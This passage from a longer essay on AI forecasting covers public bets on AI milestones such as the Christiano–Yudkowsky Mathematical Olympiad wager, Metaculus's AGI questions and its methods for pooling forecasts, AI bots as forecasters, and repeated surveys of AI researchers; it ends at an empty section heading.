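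Even if experts and superforecasters had agreed about acceleration, they would still have disagreed about its consequences. The pilot asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' all below 0.5%. Even a tenfold acceleration would not close that gap. Experts generally took rapid acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, whereas superforecasters were divided on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to slow its effects.

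These numbers are fragile. Only five of the eight experts had a relevant higher degree or had done machine-learning research, and on several questions individual answers differed by factors of about a thousand. With so few people, a median can shift by several points if one person changes their mind.

AI has come closest to reaching the milestone that forecasters would learn least from. That milestone was a score of 1.4 on RE-Bench, roughly the average of the best human results, and the best AI score at the end of 2025 was 1.13. A panel verdict that AI can replace researchers still looked some way off in November 2026, when even the AI Futures Project did not expect AI to surpass the best human researchers until 2027. METR's report that month on the pace of research inside Anthropic bears more directly on acceleration than any of these milestones.

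The month-long projects are harder to check. When the pilot came out, METR listed longer evaluations of AI research ability as future work. The software tasks behind its time horizons are far shorter than a month.

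## The Mathematical Olympiad bet and other public wagers

People who want to bet about AI first have to find a question they answer differently, something like a crux. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the dangers of advanced AI, spent hours looking for one in 2021 and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky won, but the result had little bearing on the argument that led to the bet.

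### The search for a question

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI would transform the world gradually or abruptly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Christiano expected world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double within four years before it ever doubled within one. He thought weaker versions of transformative AI would come first and already be changing the economy. Yudkowsky thought the decisive AI might be more like the first aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines hadn't. He also thought regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy, so growth might not speed up beforehand. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

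In September 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky tried to turn this disagreement into a bet. Christiano was willing to bet on almost any measurable quantity. But Yudkowsky also expected most measured trends to continue in the short run, so he thought he and Christiano would make the same forecasts from the same graphs. Each thought his view fitted the present world well. Yudkowsky named some events that would favour Christiano, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. But Christiano's view didn't require these events to happen soon, so Yudkowsky could lose a bet on them but had no clear way to win it.

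Christiano and Yudkowsky also considered a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that the proof would come before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky gave a 40% to 65% chance that it would come before AI ended the world, with the lower figure applying if the end was only about five years away. The proof came in November 2026, well before any such growth. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The community that maintains Lean certified the proof as correct the day after its release. If the two questions are treated as the same, the proof was at most about twice as likely under Yudkowsky's forecast as under Christiano's. Christiano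 had also said that such a proof wouldn't surprise him much.

### The terms of the Olympiad bet

The Olympiad gives high-school students six problems over two days. In November 2021, Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2024 at about 1%, and soon gave 4% for 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano then looked through ten past contests and found that solving four problems had been enough for gold more often than he remembered, and that some types of problem looked easy for a machine. He doubled his estimate to 8%, but kept 4% as the chance that an AI would solve a contest's most difficult problem, which he considered a harder test.

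*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives the final terms. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest reached the gold standard, within the normal time limits, at any of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. The stake was credibility, and a win would give him "1 bit of epistemic credit", which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.

Christiano also wrote down how an AI winning gold would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would change them less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems, and not at all for a silver or bronze. These numbers are consistent with his 8% forecast, since his 25% would have to fall only to about 23.7% if no AI won gold.

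### Gold in July 2025

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced in July 2025 that an experimental language model had scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold. Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that three former medallists graded the model's proofs for OpenAI, while the Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's.

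The mix of problems at the 2025 Olympiad happened to favor the AI models. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five problems the models solved between 5 and 25 and the sixth 50. Google's AlphaProof system had already solved a problem rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad, where it reached silver. The 2025 contest had no problem rated between 25 and 50, the range that would have shown whether the new models could do more. Epoch AI was more impressed by their reliability, since each had only one submission and made no logical errors in its five proofs.

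A market on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, would resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. It resolved "yes" in December 2025, after Christiano confirmed the result. Christiano's prediction about the hardest problem also held up, but Yudkowsky never gave a competing number for it.

Before the contest, Christiano posted an assessment of his forecasts on the page for the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He thought his very low early estimates came from overrating the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew, and that a wish to be consistent had probably kept his final number too low. But he attributed more of the gap to AI itself, because public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky had treated a quick Olympiad win as a sign that his own view was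 right and large rises in GDP as a sign that Christiano's was, and he called these two signs a "pretty bare portfolio".

### How far one result should move an observer

If each man's number is the probability of an AI gold given his general view of AI progress, the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's (16% against 8%). If no AI had won gold, that result would have been about 1.1 times as likely on Christiano's view (92% against 84%).

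| Confidence in Yudkowsky's view before | After an AI gold | If no AI had won gold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 90% | 95% | 89% |

An observer who started with 10% confidence in Yudkowsky's view would need seven independent wins like this one to pass 90%. Christiano would have needed about eight failures by AI to gain as much credit as Yudkowsky got from one success. Both forecasts were poor, with Brier scores of 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano. Christiano's 8% was close to what experts in the 2022 tournament had given.

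Even a factor of two is probably too large an update. Neither man had worked on automated theorem proving or spent long on the forecast. If there is an even chance that their numbers had nothing to do with their general views, and both views would then have implied 12%, the ratio falls to 14/10. An observer who started at 50% on Yudkowsky's view should then move only to 58%. When a commenter objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too strong, Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

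The AI gold changed the underlying dispute little because both views allowed for it. Christiano expected gradual progress in fields where many people are trying to improve something valuable. Theorem proving had received little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate, so a sudden advance there didn't contradict him. Yudkowsky expected surprises in general but had no particular reason to expect this one. Progress toward gold can also be read as either gradual or sudden. Google's score rose from 28 points to 35 in a year, which looks gradual, but the median forecast for an AI gold had jumped from 2043 to 2029 between July 2021 and July 2022. After the result, one reader of Christiano's post wrote that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

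### Barnett and Besiroglu's offer

The researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu used a list of milestones instead of a single event. In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, disputed a claim that there was more than a 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. They offered an even bet that no more than one of their milestones would occur by the start of 2026. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, another Manifold market, lists some of them:

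- a score above 80% on every task in MMLU
- a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator
- a training run on hardware worth $1 billion, or one using more than 10^30 computing operations

Barnett and Besiroglu also offered a version with a 2030 deadline at 3 to 1 in their favour. Two people took the bet. Barnett wrote in November 2022 that he would probably lose, and conceded in March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023, two years before the first deadline.

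The bet did accompany a real change of mind, which Barnett described in a published account. But it tested the disputed claim only loosely, because two milestones were enough for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose, and AI could reach two high benchmark scores without being extremely dangerous. The odds in the 2030 version didn't match the claim either. Accepting them required being more than 75% sure that at least two milestones would occur, whereas the original claim was only that the chance of dangerous AI was above 30%.

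### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is sceptical of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet that is still open. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they listed ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

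Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might do, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game in a few hours. Others are writing legal briefs without invented cases, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Three require Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so it must do at least one of these three even if it does everything else.

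At odds of 10 to 1, Brundage should expect to gain from the bet only if his chance of winning is above 91%. In an early forecast on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave him a 17% chance. But the odds are a poor guide to what either man believes, because the two warned readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from them and both pledged to donate their full amounts whoever wins, with the winner choosing only the charities.

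Marcus and Brundage's bet has one clear advantage over the Olympiad bet, because they agreed beforehand that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. But it tests something so broad that a panel will have to decide what counts as Pulitzer-calibre and whether the systems are general enough, which may take months. The judges may count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system for it, provided that building one would take only about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Marcus and Brundage have already clarified two tasks, including the mathematics test, which now requires success on all 20 papers. These papers mostly use definitions and theorems already in computer-readable libraries.

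Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. Shorter-term forecasts like this can give an earlier indication of who is ahead, though the final count could still depend on the three hardest tasks.

### What betting does well and badly

An offer to bet puts pressure on critics to be specific. In 2021 Yudkowsky kept saying that people who reasoned like Christiano got surprised by reality. Christiano replied that anyone who thought his reasoning was garbage should be able to name a forecast it would get wrong. Yudkowsky then made the weaker claim that the reasoning worked badly when he tried to use it himself. Christiano also had to study old Olympiad problems to set exact terms, which changed his forecast before there was any new AI progress. Because the terms were public, neither he nor Barnett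 could later claim to have expected the result.

The wording of these bets still causes trouble. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano required an AI built before the July contest. Christiano later said that he would have given 10%, not 8%, if AI companies had had until December to attempt the 2025 problems. Manifold traders argued over whether a good score on the 2024 problems would count, until Christiano ruled that it wouldn't. On another site, the market *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* depended on two outside prizes, one of which required the AI to be open source. Late in trading, people there paid 99.9 cents for a share worth a dollar if the answer was "no".

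Disputes can also continue after the loser concedes. The blogger Scott Alexander won a bet with Vitor about whether AI image generators would learn to follow complicated descriptions. Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had slightly shifted the terms, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*. Marcus, who wasn't a party to the bet, said Alexander's account of the win didn't fully engage with the case against current AI.

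Money is a weak incentive when the bet is about AI that could transform or destroy the world, because the winner may have little use for it by then. One solution is to pay the pessimist now and have them repay more if the world survives. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes such a bet, and the discussion of it shows why the terms may not appeal to the pessimist. Receiving €10,000 and repaying €20,000 after three years amounts to borrowing at 26% annual interest. An ordinary loan at 10% would be better for the pessimist whatever they believe about extinction, since they would repay neither debt if everyone died. Colbourn said he could only get loans at about that rate by putting up cryptocurrency as security, and he was also worried about losing the cryptocurrency.

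Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into the same problem with economic growth, which was much closer to their real disagreement than the Olympiad. Christiano offered a bet on it but admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end. Bets on earlier milestones avoid this problem, but those milestones are the most likely to be consistent with both sides' theories.

Winning a bet may not persuade anyone else either. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes another Olympiad bet, made in 2023 with Michael Vassar. It includes the question of "how to turn winning these sorts of bets into people actually updating".

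## Pooling forecasts: Metaculus and the mathematics of aggregation

Aggregation combines many people's forecasts into one. Like losing a bet, it doesn't oblige anyone to change their own forecast, but it often improves accuracy, as taking the median did in the 2022 tournament. The best-known pooled forecasts of AGI come from Metaculus, where anyone can post a forecast and revise it whenever they like.

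### The two AGI questions

Metaculus has asked since 2020 when "weakly general" AI will arrive, and has a second question about a more demanding kind of general AI. The early wording of the first question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest in typed conversation
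- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be able to explain what it is doing, so developers can't just combine four specialised programs. A credible statement from the developers is enough to resolve the question, and the question's author and two AI experts vote on disputed cases.

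The second question requires a harder Turing test. According to *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on Manifold, the test lasts two hours, and the judges try to expose the machine and can send it images and audio. The system also needs broad expert knowledge, coding ability and enough robotic skill to assemble a detailed model car. These requirements are close to the 2022 tournament's definition of "advanced AI".

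Weakly general AI is a much lower bar than most people's idea of AGI. A commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) pointed out that AI had already almost solved the four tasks, and that solving them would not be enough to automate all human work.

### How the dates have moved

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| August 2020 | 2032 | |
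| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| Early 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |

Metaculus's forecast date for weakly general AI came forward by 18 years in 2020, then slipped back by 15 years by October 2021. In the year to early 2023, it came forward by almost 17 years and the date for general AI by about 26, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported. Part of this was a six-year drop in April 2022, soon after Google announced its language model PaLM, OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2, and DeepMind announced its Chinchilla results on how to train models more efficiently.

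In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could hold a conversation and play Atari games. One forecaster, who had doubted that anyone would bother to combine those abilities, then moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026. The change partly reflected the resolution criteria, since a company could have had all the required abilities for years without putting them into one system.

The crowd was also poor at predicting its own future views. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked what date the site's best forecasters would, on that day, predict for AGI. When the question closed in late April 2022, the crowd's median answer was May 2035, and it gave a 25% chance that the answer would be before May 2031. The best forecasters' date turned out to be June 2030.

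Metaculus's forecast dates for AGI moved later between early 2023 and late October 2025, by 21 months for the weaker question, by then called *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020), and by 20 months for general AI. A commenter on *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10* had fitted a line to the forecasts made since the start of 2022 and found that the date was getting earlier by 16 years per year, which would put AGI at 31 October 2023. Another commenter replied that the same data showed one steep fall in early 2022 and little change since, a reading that fits the later forecasts better.

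FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that during 2025 several prominent forecasters had also moved their dates later. Everyone in its comparison who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier.

### Four ways to combine forecasts

Suppose three people give a 2%, 10% and 60% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2030. The pooled forecast depends heavily on the rule used to combine them.

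| Rule | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| Mean | 24% |
| Median | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with exponent 1.5 | 5.5% |

The third figure comes from converting the probabilities to odds (0.0204, 0.111 and 1.5), multiplying them together and taking the cube root, which gives odds of 0.150, or 13%. Extremizing pushes a forecast away from 50%. Here, raising the odds to the power of 1.5 gives 0.058, or 5.5%.

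The mean is right if one of the three people has the correct model of AI progress and each is equally likely to be that person. The chance of the milestone is then a third of 2%, plus a third of 10%, plus a third of 60%.

A median limits the effect of mistaken or joke forecasts. If the person at 60% went up to 99%, the median would stay at 10%, while the mean would rise to 37% and the geometric mean of odds to 38%. A single forecast of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts were. But ignoring extreme forecasts can also be a mistake. *Metaculus and medians* discusses a forecast of monkeypox infections with a median of about 250,000. Its mean was about 1.7 million because it gave some probability to a vast outbreak, and the mean matters more to someone deciding how much to prepare.

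The geometric mean of odds fits well with Bayesian updating. If all three people see a new result and give it a likelihood ratio of 3, the pooled forecast is 31% whether they update before or after pooling. With the ordinary mean, it is 38% if they update first and 49% if they pool first.

Extremizing makes sense when people have separate evidence. If the three forecasters started at 50% and then learned entirely different things, the right way to combine their forecasts would be to multiply their odds, which gives 0.3%, the same as extremizing with an exponent of 3. If they had all seen the same evidence and read it the same way, none of them would have anything to add, and the exponent should be 1. Using an exponent of 1.5 means assuming that their evidence overlaps a good deal.

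The starting point matters just as much. If the three had all begun at 10%, one would have found evidence against the milestone, one nothing useful, and one strong evidence for it. Combining their separate evidence would then give 22%, so extremizing away from 50% would have moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Forecasters of AGI don't share a starting point, so it is hard to say which way their pooled forecast should move.

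### Weighting by record and by recency

On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes the median of its users' forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. On questions about dates, it averages users' probability distributions and reports the median of the result as the headline date. With n forecasters, roughly √n new forecasts are enough to change the community's answer substantially. The question on weakly general AI had about 1,700 forecasters in October 2025, so about 41 new forecasts would be enough. A large move in the date may therefore mean that a few dozen people reacted to the news while most of the others left their forecasts unchanged.

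Old forecasts deserve less weight. Over all Metaculus questions, the community's Brier score averaged 0.153 across a question's lifetime and 0.121 just before the answer was known. But these averages don't show how quickly the weight should fall. In *Kairosis*, Hassoun, MacKay and Powell propose looking for the moment when the pattern of forecasts changed and giving the most weight to those made afterwards. Forecasts then wouldn't lose weight just because time had passed without news.

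The evidence for weighting forecasts by skill is clearer, and some of it comes from AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in Metaculus's summer tournament, a team of the ten best bots lost to a team of professional forecasters by 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots did a little better than the top bot alone, and that adding many weaker bots made the forecasts worse. Metaculus chose the team members by their scores on other questions, so the best ten weren't selected for good luck on the questions used for the comparison. AGI forecasters can't be ranked this way because they have no comparable record on AGI.

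### Metaculus's record on AI

In 2023 Metaculus examined its record on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 questions with numerical answers. It scored both the community forecast and the "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to people with good records and then extremizes the result. One way to score a numerical forecast is to treat it as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the value will be below 10 or below 11, and average the Brier scores.

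| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baseline on yes-or-no questions is a forecast of 50% every time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score 0.207 by always giving about 71% to the more likely answer. On questions of all kinds, the community scored 0.126, equivalent to about 85%. The site's track-record page had shown a score of 0.237 for AI questions, which led critics to call the crowd's performance close to chance, but Metaculus replied that this figure covered only some of the questions.

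Saying 50% every time is an easy baseline to beat. If 30% of the 64 questions had resolved "yes", someone who knew only that rate and said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, almost the same as the community.

Metaculus also argued that AI questions are harder, and that a perfectly calibrated crowd with these forecasts would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, an earlier check, supports this. The crowd scored 0.2027, and perfect calibration would have given 0.2032. So its forecasts seem to have been well calibrated but not very informative.

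The community's forecasts were less accurate further ahead. On the 13 AI questions that had a forecast a year before they resolved, the community scored 0.254, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. On 334 questions of all kinds, it scored 0.145 a year ahead. Thirteen questions are very few, but AGI forecasts usually look much further ahead than a year. The AI questions also covered laws, funding and the popularity of research fields, so doing well on them wouldn't necessarily mean that someone could predict when AGI will arrive.

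The comparison gives only mixed support for extremizing. The Metaculus Prediction did better than the community on yes-or-no questions and slightly worse on numerical ones. On the numerical questions, the community was already overconfident in its worst misses, and extremizing increased that overconfidence. The Metaculus Prediction also weights forecasters by skill, so its gain on yes-or-no questions may have little to do with extremizing.

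### Accuracy without agreement

For a pool that uses the mean, there is an exact relation between accuracy and disagreement:

average member's Brier score = pool's Brier score + variance of the members' forecasts

Suppose the milestone in the example is not reached. The three people's scores are 0.0004, 0.01 and 0.36, which average 0.123. Their mean forecast of 24% scores 0.058. The difference, 0.066, is the variance of their forecasts, and it would be the same if the milestone were reached. Pooling improves the score only because the three disagree.

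A pooled forecast can therefore be good even if its members still disagree. Suppose half the members of a group give each event in a series a 90% chance, and the other half give each a 50% chance. If 70% of the events happen, the group's mean forecast of 70% is perfectly calibrated, even if neither half ever learns why the other disagrees.

The median can also hide how forecasters are divided. If 49 forecasters expect AGI in 2030, 49 expect it in 2060, and two expect it in 2045, the median is 2045, which 98 of the 100 think is wrong. If the two in the middle change their forecasts to 2030, the median falls by 15 years, although the other 98 forecasts are the same.

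Publishing a range helps only partly. In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast gave a 50% chance that general AI would arrive between October 2028 and June 2045. That range could come from a crowd in which everyone is very unsure, or from one divided into confident camps. New evidence might move the unsure forecasters together, but the confident camps could each explain it in their own way, as A and B did with the benchmark scores. A government that has to choose one date for planning may not care which kind of crowd produced the range. Anyone trying to resolve the disagreement needs the individual forecasts and the reasons for them.

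### Copying the crowd

Metaculus users can see the community's forecast, and some defer to it. The forecaster who changed dates after Gato admitted to deferring somewhat. Deferring can be sensible for an individual, for much the same reasons philosophers give for moving towards one's peers. But if ten people study a question and ninety copy their median, the result looks like close agreement among a hundred people but has only the evidence of ten. Extremizing such a forecast would be a mistake because it would count the same evidence many times.

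Scoring doesn't remove the temptation to copy the crowd. *Metaculus Introduces New Forecast Scores, New Leaderboard* describes one score that compares a forecaster with chance and another that compares them with other forecasters. Someone who copies a crowd that beats chance will earn points on the first, and usually on the second too, because the pooled forecast tends to beat the average forecaster.

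*How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality* looked for herding on Metaculus and found little evidence of it. Forecasters chose the existing median more often than expected, even after accounting for their preference for multiples of five, but the effect didn't seem to grow with the number of forecasters. This doesn't rule out copying on the AGI questions, where no outcome corrects the forecasters. The analysis would also miss people who read the same few blog posts and arrive at similar dates without looking at the median.

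Copying can also hurt accuracy. Metaculus tuned one bot's instructions so that its forecasts would match the community's. On live questions in autumn 2025, this bot averaged 2.76 points, while the same model with ordinary instructions averaged 4.71, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's studies.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could in principle serve as a neutral party in a dispute like this because they have no reputation to defend, and they now forecast well enough for the idea to be taken seriously. Metaculus compares a team of ten bots with a team of ten professionals, whose forecasts it hides so that the bots can't copy them. It scores both teams with a version of the logarithmic score. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that means the professionals typically gave about 22%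 more probability to the right answer. The gap shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer.

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance, though that doesn't prove the teams are equal. Even the spring result was consistent with anything from a professional lead of about five points to a bot lead of about two. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The cup is open to both people and machines.

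AI's skill at forecasting is itself a capability that people forecast. In October 2025, the trend on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing comparison of AI and human forecasters, pointed to AI matching superforecasters in November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded in July 2026 that this had probably happened. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result, partly because an AI that relies on market prices has to change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting to news.

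It is much less clear how well bots forecast AI itself. The Metaculus tournaments include AI questions, but the spring results break scores down only by question type, not by subject. The nearest evidence comes from *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), which tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions. All 12 did worse on science and technology questions than they did overall. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.149 on those questions and 0.135 on the full set (lower is better). The science and technology questions may simply have been harder, and the models are now old. The full set also resolved after 38 days on average, so the study, like superforecasters' records, mainly tests short-range forecasts.

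A bot's owner can wipe its memory, which is impossible with a human forecaster. Someone could therefore ask a bot to forecast the date of a milestone with and without a particular piece of evidence, and measure how much the evidence changes the forecast. This works only if the model hasn't already learned the evidence in training. Telling a model to ignore what it has learned is no substitute. One study covered in *AI forecasting in 2026* found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore information and models that had never learned it.

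Bots also have priors. Metaculus tells its own bots, in its standard instructions, that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice on most questions, but it was a large part of what the sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about in the 2023 collaboration, so a bot with these instructions starts with a prior that favours the sceptics' view.

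Bots may also be weak at conditional questions, which would help most because finding a crux requires conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in around late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts interviewed for the post expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasting.

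## Surveys of AI experts and what a repeated panel shows

Metaculus forecasts come from whoever chooses to post one, while a survey goes to a defined group, such as researchers who have published at major AI conferences. A survey can therefore in principle show what a field believes, but the answers depend heavily on how the organisers phrase the questions. To find out whether anyone has changed their mind, the organisers have to survey the same people again.

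### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times. It asks some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

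The table gives the year by which respondents as a group gave each a 50% chance of happening. The numbers of respondents are from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Most of the forecasts from surveys up to 2023 are from Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and those from the 2024 survey are from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

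| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 100 years away (median answer) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 figure for occupations, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), isn't strictly comparable with the other dates because it is the median answer. The others come from fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves.

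The forecast date for AI that can do every task hardly moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts also asked about the same 32 specific tasks in both years. Their dates came forward by only one year on average, and eleven moved later. Respondents already expected most of these tasks within a decade, which left little room for a large shift. But the difference also suggests that in 2023 many researchers revised their general impression of AI more than their view of any particular ability.

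A change in who answered could explain some of the movement. The first two surveys covered authors from two conferences and the 2023 survey covered authors from six publication venues, although Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference. In 2024 AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10% of recipients replied. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from. The results were more than 18 months old when they came out in September 2026.

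### How wording changes the date

The forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 104 years later than the date for every task in the 2022 survey, 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier.

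Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest possible reasons. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought only of physical work when they read "occupation", or answered about adoption despite the instructions.

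The answer format also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents estimated when the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

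The well-known date of 2047 is therefore an average over two answer formats, and it leaves out everyone who answered about occupations. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the same data, combining the answers on tasks and occupations, fitting more flexible curves and taking the median instead of the mean. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The original method had put the 80% date for occupations at 2843.

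These surveys are better evidence of a trend than of a date. Forecasts under both wordings moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, but the gap between the two forecasts in 2023 was five times as large as that year's 13-year shift.

Rewording a question doesn't always change the answers much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that four versions of a question about outcomes as bad as human extinction got similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5% on three and 10% on the fourth. The format of the answer can matter more than the wording. In an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as lightning strikes.

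Researchers may also underestimate how much they disagree. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much their forecast of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% thought it differed a lot, although individual forecasts covered a very wide range.

### How the expert panel works

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, surveys the same people every month and is due to run for at least three years. Its first report covers 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and a sample of the American public answer the same questions.

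The institute tried to fix several weaknesses of earlier surveys. Each question comes with written resolution criteria and background data, and panelists earn more if they forecast accurately. They also spend longer on each survey than most people spend on one, with a median of 44 minutes for experts, 90 for superforecasters and 29 for members of the public.

Recruitment was still difficult, with 57 of the 1,640 industry professionals and 61 of the 719 computer scientists on the institute's list taking part. The institute gives more weight to responses from the kinds of people who were less likely to join, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that this left the main conclusions unchanged. The weights rely on traits the institute has recorded, such as someone's field, so they can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as a stronger interest in AI among those who joined.

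The panel's four groups of experts gave similar forecasts, even though economists have a reputation for being sceptical about AI and company staff for being enthusiastic. Most of the disagreement was within each group. For example, a quarter of all the experts expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the sales revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected them to bring in less than 10%.

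### Doubt within people and disagreement between them

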